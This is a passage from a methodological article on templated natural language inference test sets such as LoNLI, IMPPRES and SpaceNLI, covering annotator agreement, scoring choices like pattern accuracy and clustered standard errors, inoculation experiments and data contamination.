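Two annotators are too few to reliably find differences in how people read a template. Suppose a template has two readings that lead to different labels, and half of all people consistently choose each one. Two annotators will give the same label half of the time, which makes the template look undisputed. Three annotators will all agree in 25% of cases, and five in about 6%. Labeling more instances of the template doesn't help, since a person who takes "some" to mean "not all" for banknotes will do the same for light bulbs.

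In LoNLI's check, two people labelled the same five instances of each template, giving 3,630 labels in total. For the same number of labels, ten people could each have labelled a different instance of each template. If people were evenly divided over a template's label, all ten would agree only 0.2% of the time. The chance of missing a fault that affects 10% of a template's instances would fall from 59% to 35%. However, only one person would see each instance, so a careless answer would be harder to tell from a bad filling. The authors could recheck every instance whose label differed from the template's majority.

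### Two gold labels, or a stated reading

When readers disagree on a label, a test author can record both answers. IMPPRES, which Paloma Jeretic and colleagues released in 2020, gives every pair a logical label and a pragmatic (conversational) label. In one pair on Hugging Face, the premise is "These computers or dresses would irritate Veronica" and the hypothesis is that the two wouldn't both irritate her. The logical label is neutral because "or" allows both, but the pragmatic label is entailment because a speaker who meant both would have said "and".

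A tester can score a model against each column separately. A model that always follows one reading does well on the column for that reading, while a model that switches between readings does poorly on both. LoNLI's single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these models. Tarunesh and colleagues agree that a model should be consistent when nothing in the input indicates which reading to use. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on a small part of LoNLI, it moved towards the logical reading.

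For a language model that takes instructions, the tester can simply state the reading. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested this with "not". Their items are sets of rules in which "not" means roughly that something can't be established, and logicians have several definitions of that. The definitions differ when rules form a loop. For example, suppose that Ann is on duty if Ben is not, and Ben is on duty if Ann is not. There are two consistent accounts, one with only Ann on duty and one with only Ben. Whether Ann is on duty depends on the definition:

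| Reading of "not" | When a statement counts as true | Is Ann on duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | It holds in at least one consistent account. | yes |
| Skeptical | It holds in every consistent account. | no |
| Well-founded | It can be established without relying on such a loop. | undefined |
| Negation as failure | A step-by-step search proves it, taking "not" as true when a search fails. | the search never ends |

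Bao and colleagues generated 120 rule sets and used logic programs to compute the answer under each reading, with no human annotation. They then asked six models about each rule set, once without naming a reading and once for each of the four. These are the accuracies when the prompt named the reading:

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
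| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |

When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer on all 120 rule sets. They gave a definite answer if the loop could be settled beyond doubt, and otherwise answered that it could not be determined. A test that based its gold labels on one of the four readings without stating which would have marked some of these answers wrong, even though both models can apply all four readings perfectly.

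The open models' errors are harder to interpret. Between 47% and 69% of their wrong answers matched the same model's answers without instructions, which could mean they fell back on a default reading. But each question has only two or three possible answers, so many matches would occur by chance. These models also often changed their answers when the order of the rules changed.

The logic programs guarantee that the computed labels are correct for the formal rules, but the models are given English sentences that another program wrote from those rules. Somebody should check that a reader would recover the same rules from the English. A handful of instances per sentence pattern would be enough, because there are few patterns.

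The same approach would work for LoNLI's doubled templates. A tester could specify in the prompt that "some" is compatible with "all" for the quantifier copy and means "some but not all" for the implicature copy. Both labels would then be correct, and any other answer would be a real error. A BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI can't follow instructions, so the tester has to choose one reading in advance or score both.

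## What a score on a templated set measures

Even if every gold label is right, the meaning of a 68% accuracy on a templated set depends on whether the average gives equal weight to instances, templates or capabilities. LoNLI, for example, has 17 capabilities, each with between 2 and 62 templates, and each template has 1,000 instances.

### Averages over the whole suite

Tarunesh and colleagues tested the same four models, all fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on both of their suites. The LoNLI figures come from the first version of that paper, from December 2021:

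| Model | MultiNLI | First suite (194 templates) | LoNLI (363 templates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.2% | 54.6% | 50.9% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 59.4% | 53.4% |
| RoBERTa | 90.2% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| DeBERTa | 91.3% | 69.9% | 69.8% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so the suite averages add nothing to the ranking. They do show that models with MultiNLI scores of 82% to 91% mislabel many pairs of short, simple sentences. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because guessing scores differ between the two sets. Always giving the same answer gets about a third of MultiNLI's pairs right, but guessing between entailment and contradiction gets nearly half of LoNLI's right, which is barely below DistilBERT's 50.9%.

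BERT's average fell by six points from the first suite to LoNLI, although the model hadn't changed. Tarunesh and colleagues had added many templates for abilities that BERT is bad at, such as comparison and time.

The average score also depends on how the templates are weighted. The first suite has only 100 instances for each template on world and taxonomic knowledge, so in an average over instances each of these counts a tenth as much as any other template. LoNLI has 1,000 instances for every template, so averaging over instances or over templates gives DeBERTa the same score, 69.8%. Weighting the 17 capabilities equally gives 75.1%. This score is higher because the Boolean, comparative and temporal capabilities, on which DeBERTa scored between 61% and 74%, contain 176 of the 363 templates. World knowledge, on which it scored 99%, has only two.

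Weighting each capability equally has a different problem, because one world-knowledge template then counts as much as 31 Boolean ones. Neither weighting reflects how often people need these abilities.

### Why templates need a partner with another label

An average over one template can be just as misleading. One template in the first suite gives two people's birth years and a true statement about who was born before or after whom. RoBERTa got 95.6% of its instances right. A second template pairs the same kind of premise with a false statement, labeled contradiction. RoBERTa got 0% of those right because it answered "entailment" almost regardless of the years.

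Two such templates, with nearly the same wording and different gold labels, form a *label-swapped pair*. Suppose a model ignores the years and answers "entailment" for a share $e$ of the items and "contradiction" for a share $c$. Its accuracy will be $e$ on the first template and $c$ on the second, and since the shares can't add up to more than 1,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{entailment}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{contradiction}} = e + c \le 1$$

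A model must therefore have a sum clearly above 100% before its scores are evidence that it compared anything. Here are four pairs from the first suite, with the accuracy on the entailment template first:

| Hypothesis is about | BERT | Sum | RoBERTa | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who was born before or after whom | 2.7%, 95.8% | 98.5% | 95.6%, 0% | 95.6% |
| who was born earlier or later | 93.0%, 0.2% | 93.2% | 99.9%, 0% | 99.9% |
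| which job "he" or "she" has | 99.5%, 4.7% | 104.2% | 97.7%, 92.6% | 190.3% |
| who learnt from or borrowed from whom | 85.2%, 24.0% | 109.2% | 89.4%, 71.5% | 160.9% |

If Tarunesh and colleagues had written only the entailment template for "before" and "after", RoBERTa would have seemed able to compare birth years and BERT would have seemed unable to. With only the contradiction template, the reverse would have seemed true. When "before" was replaced with "earlier than", BERT switched from nearly always answering "contradiction" to nearly always answering "entailment". This change of default answer raised its score on the "earlier" entailments without improving its ability to compare years.

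The third row shows a pair of scores from a model that has the ability. RoBERTa matched "he" and "she" to the right names under both labels. BERT scored higher on the entailment template, 99.5% to RoBERTa's 97.7%, but got almost none of the contradictions right.

A pair of templates that covers only entailment and contradiction can't reveal a model that never answers "neutral". A third template could test this by giving the birth years of Grace and Susan, but not Helen, and claiming that Susan was born before Helen.

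### Identical items with different labels

LoNLI has three pairs of templates with the same wording but different labels. A model that always gives the same wording the same label must miss one template in each pair, so it can't score above 360 out of 363, or 99.2%, on the whole suite.

The limit matters more within a heading. Two of the 16 quantifier templates have a copy with the conversational label, so a model that consistently takes the conversational reading can score at most 87.5% on quantifiers.

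A tester can also use the copies to work out which answers a model gave. On the pair that goes from "all" to "some", DeBERTa scored 0% under the logical label (entailment) and 100% under the conversational one (contradiction), so it always took the conversational reading. RoBERTa scored 7.8% and 27.5%, so the other 65% or so of its answers must have been "neutral", which is wrong on both readings. BERT scored 0% on both copies, so it answered "neutral" every time.

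### Variation within one template

A template's accuracy is an average over fillers, and the fillers can make a large difference even if they have nothing to do with the label. Tarunesh and colleagues examined BERT on the "but not" template ("Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer"). They generated 100 instances for each combination of a profession and a gender, with both names in an instance of the same gender. Here are eight of their 16 professions:

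| Profession | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0% | 1% |
| politician | 2% | 35% |
| writer | 3% | 7% |
| accountant | 12% | 35% |
| singer | 49% | 77% |
| teacher | 62% | 63% |
| doctor | 80% | 77% |
| professor | 92% | 83% |

The logic of the sentence is the same in every row. BERT's accuracy is 29% over all 16 professions, but it would have been 2% if the lexicon had contained only engineer, poet, entrepreneur and writer, and 73% with only singer, teacher, doctor and professor. An author who chose one of these short lists without thinking about it would have reached a very different conclusion about BERT and "but not".

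Gender mattered a lot for some professions, such as politician and singer, and little for others. In a second template, with instances like "Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer", gender made almost no difference but the adjective did. BERT's accuracy was between 0% and 3% for "big", between 55% and 61% for "old" and "tall", and 99% or more for "tiny" and "creepy". Its 56.3% on this template is therefore an average over adjectives it nearly always gets right and others it nearly always gets wrong, and doesn't show that it half understands comparatives in general.

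Tarunesh and colleagues also tried to measure the influence of fillers across the whole suite by fitting a linear regression that predicts accuracy from the kinds of slot in a template, the 20 most common other words and the label. The slot for years had a large negative coefficient for all the models. But years occur mainly in the birth-year templates, so this coefficient doesn't separate the effect of the year from the difficulty of those templates. The experiment with professions is more convincing because it changed only one word at a time.

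### Pass, unsure and fail

Tarunesh and colleagues count a model as passing a template if its accuracy on it is above 80%, failing if it is below 20%, and "unsure" in between. In the first suite, BERT was unsure on 58 of the 194 templates, DistilBERT on 52 and RoBERTa on 28.

The word "unsure" is misleading because it describes how the answers vary across instances, not the model's confidence in any one of them. A model could give the "engineer" and "professor" instances opposite labels with complete confidence and still fall in the middle band.

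Sorting templates into bands by accuracy shows the difference between two models that both average 50%. One passes half of its templates and fails the other half, which is a clear pattern that somebody can investigate. The other gets half of the examples in every template right, so its answers depend on the words that fill the slots.

### Pattern accuracy

*Pattern accuracy*, which Abzianidze and colleagues introduced with SpaceNLI, turns the bands into one adjustable measure. It is the share of templates on which a model gets at least a fraction $t$ of the instances right:

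$$PA_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\text{correct answers on template } i}{M_i} \ge t\right]$$

$N$ is the number of templates, $M_i$ is the number of instances of template $i$, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. SpaceNLI has 160 templates with 200 instances each, so at a threshold of 0.95 a template counts only if the model gets at least 190 instances right.

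Two of the seven models that Abzianidze and colleagues tested are versions of DeBERTaV3 with different fine-tuning data. The table shows these two and two others. I have added a model that always answers "entailment", whose scores follow from the share of templates with that label:

| Model | Accuracy | PA at 0.5 | PA at 0.9 | PA at 0.95 | PA at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, trained without SNLI | 66.5% | 68.8% | 51.2% | 44.4% | 33.8% |
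| DeBERTaV3, trained with SNLI | 59.6% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| ALBERT | 57.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| DeBERTa, trained on MultiNLI only | 54.1% | 55.6% | 45.6% | 42.5% | 36.2% |
| Always "entailment" | 36.2% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

The most accurate model drops to third place at the 0.95 threshold. It gets at least half of the instances right on 110 templates, but reaches 95% on only 71 of them. ALBERT's count falls from 94 to 77. Most of the top model's accuracy lead therefore comes from templates that it solves for some nouns but not others. ALBERT leads it by only six templates at 0.95, though, so this is stronger evidence that the top model is inconsistent than that ALBERT is better.

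Ordinary accuracy is what remains if one averages pattern accuracy over all thresholds. Let $s_i$ be the model's accuracy on template $i$. That template counts at every threshold from 0 up to $s_i$ and at none above, so it contributes exactly $s_i$ to the area under the curve:

$$\int_0^1 PA_t \, dt = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i = \text{accuracy}$$

A templated set can be scored by the share of templates on which a model labels at least a given fraction of the instances correctly. When all templates have the same number of instances, as in SpaceNLI, accuracy equals the average of this share over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Accuracy therefore gives low thresholds, such as a tenth of a template's instances, the same weight as high ones.

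The last row of the table shows the weakness of pattern accuracy. A model that ignores the premise is perfectly consistent, so at the threshold of 1.0 it ties with ALBERT and beats the most accurate model. High thresholds reward a fixed answer on every template where that answer is right. Pattern accuracy therefore needs label-swapped pairs as much as ordinary accuracy does. If a pair counted only when the model passed both templates, a fixed answer would get no credit.

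For each template, Abzianidze and colleagues also calculated the mean and standard deviation of the probability that a RoBERTa model gave to the correct label. One of the least stable templates has the premise that Mary has hidden the cup behind the cabinet and the hypothesis that the cup is not in the cabinet. The model gave the correct label, "entailment", an average probability of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so changing only the nouns could move that probability from near 1 to near 0.

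### How many items a templated set is worth

In the first suite, RoBERTa scored 67% on quantifiers, with 12 templates of 1,000 instances each. If these were 12,000 independent questions, the standard error of the score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

But they aren't independent. If RoBERTa has got one instance of a template right, it will probably get the next one right too. Statisticians handle this with an *effective sample size*. If $n$ items come in groups of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group, then

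$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If $r = 0.5$, the 12,000 instances are equivalent to 12,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 24 independent items. The standard error is then nearly 10 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 48% to 86%.

Adding more instances per template hardly helps. As $m$ grows, the effective size approaches the number of templates divided by $r$, which is 24 here. Ten instances per template, or 120 in all, would already give an effective size of about 22. Doubling the number of templates would double the effective size.

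The value of $r$ is the variance of the template accuracies divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall accuracy. It is 1 if a model gets each template either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 0 if its accuracy is the same on all of them. SpaceNLI's pattern accuracies give a lower limit on $r$, because they show how much a model's accuracy varies across templates. For the DeBERTaV3 model trained without SNLI, $r$ is at least about 0.5, and for the one trained with SNLI it is at least about 0.7. It is therefore realistic to assume that $r$ is 0.5, at least for models of this kind.

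With these values, SpaceNLI's 32,000 instances are equivalent to at most about 320 independent items for the first model and 230 for the second. The 6.9-point gap between the models is at most about 1.6 times its standard error if their results are treated as independent. Since both models answered the same items, comparing them template by template could show more clearly whether they differ.

The larger standard error applies to general claims, such as how well RoBERTa handles quantifiers in any template someone might write. For a claim about only these 12 templates, a standard error of 0.4 points is about right. The formula also treats the templates as independent, although many are variants of one another. In the first suite, RoBERTa treated "respectively" the same way with two, three and four people, so the same behavior was counted several times. The effective sample size is therefore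 probably smaller than 24.

### One trained copy of a model

Tarunesh and colleagues used a single fine-tuned version of each model, so the scores for "BERT" in these tables come from one trained copy. Another copy could score differently because fine-tuning involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times to see how much scores vary between training runs. The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. They scored between 0% and 66.2% on the part of HANS where the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The MultiNLI scores were too similar to help anyone choose a copy that would do well on these HANS examples.

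*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) reports the same instability in several NLI and reading-comprehension challenge sets, and attributes it mainly to the high correlation between examples within a set. If all the examples are alike, a small difference in training can change the answers to nearly all of them, whereas on a varied test set such changes mostly cancel out. A score of 0% on one template is therefore weak evidence about an architecture until somebody has trained and tested several copies of the model.

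Large language models raise the same statistical problem, because many of their benchmarks also have groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. Evan Miller of Anthropic (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation within a group, and found that they can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. With $K$ templates of equal size, the calculation is simple. Each template's accuracy $s_i$ counts as one observation, and $\bar{s}$ is their average:

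$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}{K(K-1)}}$$

A tester needs only the accuracy on each template, which a templated suite produces anyway.

### Can people use the scores to predict a model?

Tarunesh and colleagues also studied whether test results help people predict what a model will do. In a pilot, four computer science students predicted BERT's accuracy on 25 unseen templates from the suite, which then had about 100. For each template, they had five points to bet across five accuracy ranges. Betting one point on each range would earn one point per template. The students averaged 1.19 points when they knew only BERT's accuracy for each label and 1.28 when they also knew its accuracy on each of the other templates. Tarunesh and colleagues blame the low scores on the amount of information and BERT's inconsistency within templates.

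They then used examples instead of scores. Ten former contestants in the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in analytical language puzzles, predicted a model's labels for 125 instances, five from each of 25 templates. Beside each instance they saw five similar examples with the model's predictions. A program called LIME highlighted the words in each example that seemed to have influenced the model most.

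On average, the participants predicted 58.7 of BERT's 125 answers when the similar examples came from MultiNLI, and 61.4 when they came from other templates in the suite. Guessing at random would get about 42. Some participants said they often answered at random in the MultiNLI round, which makes sense because its sentences can be long and complex. But the scores in each round varied by ±6.8, so an improvement of 2.7 among ten people could easily be chance.

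With examples from the suite, the participants correctly predicted 12.5% more of RoBERTa's answers than of BERT's, or about 69 of the 125 if the increase is relative. Six in ten also found RoBERTa easier to predict, although nobody had told them which model was which. Tarunesh and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa is more predictable.

The participants may have predicted RoBERTa's labels better for other reasons. They did the RoBERTa round last, so they had had more practice. RoBERTa is also right more often, so somebody who ignored the examples and always predicted the correct label would score higher on it than on a less accurate model. To separate predictability from accuracy, the study would need to compare the participants' scores with the scores from that strategy.

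## What passing or failing shows about a model

A model can score 0% on a template for three quite different reasons:

- The training data lacked the phenomenon. MultiNLI contains few pairs that need numerical or spatial reasoning, so a model fine-tuned on it had little opportunity to learn either.
- The model can't learn the phenomenon. A bag-of-words model can't learn who is taller than whom, however much data it gets, because it ignores word order.
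- The template is odd. Its wording may be so unusual, or its label so debatable, that a competent reader would also give the "wrong" answer.

If a model fails because of a gap in its training data, more data would fix the problem. If the model can't learn the phenomenon, it needs replacing, and if the template is odd, the template needs rewriting. A researcher can't determine from the score alone which of these to do.

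### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell a gap in the data from a weakness of the model. They take a model that does badly on a challenge set, continue its training on a small number of examples from that set, and then test it again on both the challenge set and its original test set. They call this *inoculation*, because it resembles exposing a patient to a little of a pathogen. There are three clear outcomes:

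| Challenge accuracy | Original accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| rises to about the original level | stays the same | The original training data lacked variety. |
| stays low | stays the same | The model has a weakness. |
| rises or stays low | falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artifacts that the other lacks. |

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two neural models from before BERT, ESIM and a decomposable-attention model, on small samples from five NLI challenge sets. One set adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". On both, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on the challenge set and on the original test set, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed high. Neither model improved much on a set with spelling errors. The gap also remained on a set with very long premises, but ESIM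 had lost only 2.5 points on that set before fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail the "true is true" sets because MultiNLI lacks similar examples. The oddness of the template would explain the failures equally well, since people rarely end sentences that way and a model may need only 100 examples to learn to ignore the ending. Inoculation, which fine-tunes the model on a few examples from the test set, can't separate these explanations because it would fix either problem. A template author could separate them by writing the same inference in ordinary words and checking whether the model still fails.

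The fifth set tests numerical reasoning, and ESIM again needed only 100 examples to close the gap. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially, though, and it seems unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules label 82% of the 7,596 pairs correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
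2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

None of these rules takes numbers into account. They also work badly on ordinary text, so a model that learned them would get worse at MultiNLI.

### Retraining on the semantic fragments

Richardson and colleagues used a variant of inoculation that tries to protect the original skill. For each amount of fragment data, from 50 to 3,000 examples, they trained several copies of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate. They then kept the copy *M* with the highest average of its two scores:

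$$\frac{S_{\text{frag}}(M) + S_{\text{orig}}(M)}{2}$$

$S_{\text{frag}}$ is accuracy on the fragment and $S_{\text{orig}}$ is accuracy on the original task. BERT, which had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, started with 47.3% on the logic fragments and 62.8% on the monotonicity fragments. These are the scores after retraining:

| Model | Logic fragments | Monotonicity fragments | Change on MultiNLI |
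|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | −5.9 points |
| Decomposable attention | 71.7% | 93.5% | −6.7 points |

Under the averaging rule, a copy that gains ten points on a fragment and loses eight on MultiNLI beats one that changes on neither. BERT lost little this way, but the other two models lost a good deal. Richardson and colleagues mention the alternative of maximising the fragment score among copies whose original score stays close to its best. They also warn that copies with a poorer average often did much worse on the original task. The 98% therefore shows what BERT can do with carefully chosen settings, and a researcher who fine-tunes it once might get a worse result.

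The clearest case of a model that can't learn is the decomposable-attention model on the comparative fragment. It never mastered sentences about who is taller than whom because it ignores word order. BERT's earlier failure on the same fragment suggests a gap in its training data. Failure on a template therefore depends on the model and its training, and the cause in one model needn't be the cause in another.

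BERT did well on test sentences generated by the same rules as its training sentences, but with new names of people and places. Richardson and colleagues also tried a monotonicity set in which all the nouns and verbs were new, and BERT still did well. They leave open whether it can generalise beyond the patterns in the fragments. Models that they trained only on fragments scored below chance on ordinary benchmarks, so a model can master a fragment and still be poor at NLI.

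### Training on LoNLI and on other sets

LoNLI's templates are easy to learn. Tarunesh and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on between 1% and 30% of the set and tested it on a separate 20%. When the model had already been trained on MultiNLI, 1% of the data was enough for it to reach 100% on most capabilities, but not on implicature, numerical, quantifier or taxonomic reasoning. No consistent model could get 100% on both implicature and quantifier, because the two share templates but label them differently. Without MultiNLI training, the model did very badly with 1% of the data but came close to 100% with 2%.

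One per cent of LoNLI is about 3,630 examples, or ten per template. When RoBERTa is trained on that sample, a typical test item differs from about ten training examples only in the words that fill the template's slots. The result therefore shows that RoBERTa can learn these 363 patterns from few examples, but not how it would handle a new pattern.

Training on *other* sets was mostly harmful. Tarunesh and colleagues took BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MultiNLI and trained them further on one of three sets: Salvatore and colleagues' logic pairs (CLCD), IMPPRES or Adversarial NLI. These are the changes in accuracy on some of LoNLI's capabilities, in points:

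| Capability | BERT + CLCD | BERT + IMPPRES | BERT + ANLI | RoBERTa + CLCD | RoBERTa + IMPPRES | RoBERTa + ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | +2.0 | −19.4 | −12.9 | −9.7 | −17.7 | −14.0 |
| Quantifier | −5.4 | +0.6 | −2.5 | −13.2 | −9.5 | −17.1 |
| Numerical | −15.6 | +8.7 | −4.5 | −28.3 | −13.1 | −24.5 |
| Spatial | +3.9 | 0.0 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −6.0 | −21.1 |
| Temporal | −22.6 | +0.6 | −7.4 | −30.5 | −12.0 | −15.9 |

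CLCD contains thousands of pairs about "and", "not" and "every", but it barely helped BERT with Boolean reasoning and made RoBERTa worse. Adversarial NLI lowered all eight of the capabilities that Tarunesh and colleagues report, by an average of 8.1 points for BERT and 16.6 for RoBERTa. (Their text has this the wrong way round, with BERT losing more.)

The LoNLI paper concludes that its test set is hard to solve even with additional resources. Forgetting probably explains much of this, since the paper describes no safeguard like the averaging rule. An earlier result from the same researchers supports this explanation. A RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, SNLI, Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking set scored 71.1% on their first suite, three points more than the version trained only on MultiNLI. Debatable labels may also have lowered scores, as with the CLCD pair about Lula and Yuma, which is strictly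 neutral.

### Has the model learned the ability or the pattern?

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested what BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, learns from inoculation on two phenomena. The first is comparing numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted "more than 7 years" also lasted "more than 2 years". The second is *dative alternation*, the equivalence of "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". They turned real MultiNLI sentences into 30 templates for numbers and 28 for datives by replacing at least four phrases in each sentence with slots, which crowd workers then filled.

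BERT first scored 39.8% on numbers and 50.8% on datives. Rozen and colleagues then trained it on some of the templates and tested it on the others. It did well on datives after 4,000 examples and on numbers after about 10,000, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2 to 6.5 points. Setting this loss aside, researchers using inoculation would conclude that MultiNLI lacked examples of both phenomena.

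Rozen and colleagues went further and varied one difference between training and test data at a time:

| Phenomenon | Difference between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datives | a different main verb | almost no loss |
| Datives | simple sentences in training, complex ones in the test | clearly worse than training on complex sentences |
| Numbers | simpler or more complex sentences | gaps of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples |
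| Numbers | 30–49 in training, 60–79 or 200–299 in the test | under 70%, even after 20,000 examples |

The last row contradicts the conclusion from inoculation. There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers between 30 and 49, so 20,000 examples include each pair about 50 times. Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT mostly memorised which number in each pair is larger. Testing with new names and sentences would not have revealed this. Leaving a range of numbers out of training can provide the same check for templates about birth years or distances.

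The dative templates also show how a questionable label can make a model seem to lack an ability. One premise is that "the allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land". The hypothesis leaves out the land, so the promise is "to lend Italy", and the label is contradiction. A careful reader could well answer "neutral", because a promise to lend Italy some land doesn't rule out a second, very strange promise to lend Italy itself. BERT got 2.3% of the contradictions right before the extra training and about 90% afterwards, but it may only have learned which label the test set uses.

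### What counts as a fair test of generalisation

It's debatable whether anyone should expect BERT to compare 250 with 270 after training on numbers between 30 and 49. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) propose a formal way to answer such questions. They treat a task as a tree of small functions, each of which takes the results of the ones below it. They imagine a simple learner that records every input and output of each function in the training data in a lookup table. A training set is *fair* if this learner can solve the whole task from it.

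Their example has the operators ¬ ("not") and ⇒ ("if ... then") and the values T (true) and F (false). I leave out a symbol that they use for "no change":

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ F | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ T | F ⇒ F |

The split is fair even though none of the test expressions occurs in training. The training data include ¬ applied to both T and F, and ⇒ with all four combinations of values, because ¬F counts as T and ¬T counts as F. To work out T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T, gets F, then looks up T ⇒ F and gets F. If ¬ had appeared only before F, the data would have fitted both negation and an operator that always gives T, and no learner could have known which was meant.

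Geiger and colleagues built a fair NLI set in this way from artificial sentences with two quantifiers and optional negation, adjectives and adverbs. They trained six kinds of neural model on 500,000 pairs and, as the definition requires, gave them the correct answers for the parts of each pair as well as for the whole. The lookup learner solved the task perfectly. Four standard models scored between 47% and 54%, and two models that combine premise and hypothesis step by step along the tree scored 80.2% and 90.3%. Missing data can't explain the standard models' failure, so Geiger and colleagues attribute it to the models' architecture. None of the models was pre-trained, so the result is weak evidence about BERT or its successors.

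Leave-one-out training on LoNLI is unfair by this standard, because it removes all examples of a capability from the training data and then tests the model on that capability. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, think the standard is too strict. They agree that fair data are sufficient for expecting a model to generalise, but deny that they are necessary, because people easily understand sentence structures they have never met.

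They support this with small Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, which they trained to translate sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects. The models scored 0%. The average rose to 32.0% (± 17.6 between training runs) when the training data also included phrases of another kind, like "a man painting the spaceship", as both subjects and objects. Adding them only as subjects gave 0.2%. In a related experiment, Moisio and colleagues enlarged the training set by 60% by swapping words in existing sentences, and accuracy didn't rise.

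A model can sometimes pass a test that is unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, and failing such a test doesn't show that the model can't learn the ability it tests. The experiment also suggests that adding more kinds of sentence helps a model generalise where adding more fillers for the same sentence doesn't.

### Language models may have seen the templates

A language model that answers from a prompt needs no training on the challenge set, but its pre-training data may have included the set. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of contamination. In *test data contamination*, the training data contained the test items or near-copies of them. In *task contamination*, it contained many examples of the same kind. A model trained on 10,000 similar maths questions may answer a new one by completing a familiar pattern, whereas a model trained on three may still have to reason.

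Templated test sets can end up in a model's training data, and their repetition can make their patterns familiar to the model. LoNLI is on public websites with its labels, and it has 1,000 instances per template. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traces how benchmark items get into web text and finds that papers and blogs often quote them as examples. Most of the contaminated items it found appeared with both the question and the answer. Any paper that prints a table of templates with gold labels adds to this exposure.

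The best recent evidence on NLI suggests that shortcuts matter more than memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI pairs, which leaves many of them impossible for people to label. They then measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

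Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the normal pairs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy without nouns, and $c$ is chance accuracy, a third for NLI. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on MultiNLI and kept 70% of its advantage over chance, so it got about 72% right without nouns. Models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI.

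If memory explained this, models should do better on pairs whose text occurred in their pre-training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked four open models and found that they did not. They also made 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and all eight language models showed the same pattern on them. The models kept more of their accuracy on pairs in MultiNLI's style than on pairs written without its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When they removed the small words that carry these cues, this difference reversed.

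Even if no model has seen a new templated test set, its wording can still give away the labels.

In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Llama 2 7B by training it further on SNLI and MultiNLI, which raised its SNLI score from 41.1% to 53.8%. Its score on their own logic questions, which fill logical formulas with sentences from the same two corpora, rose only from 26.9% to 28.1%. They conclude that contamination hardly affects the new questions, but these have four options, so both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Testing a model that can answer some of the questions would be more informative.

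### Generating new instances

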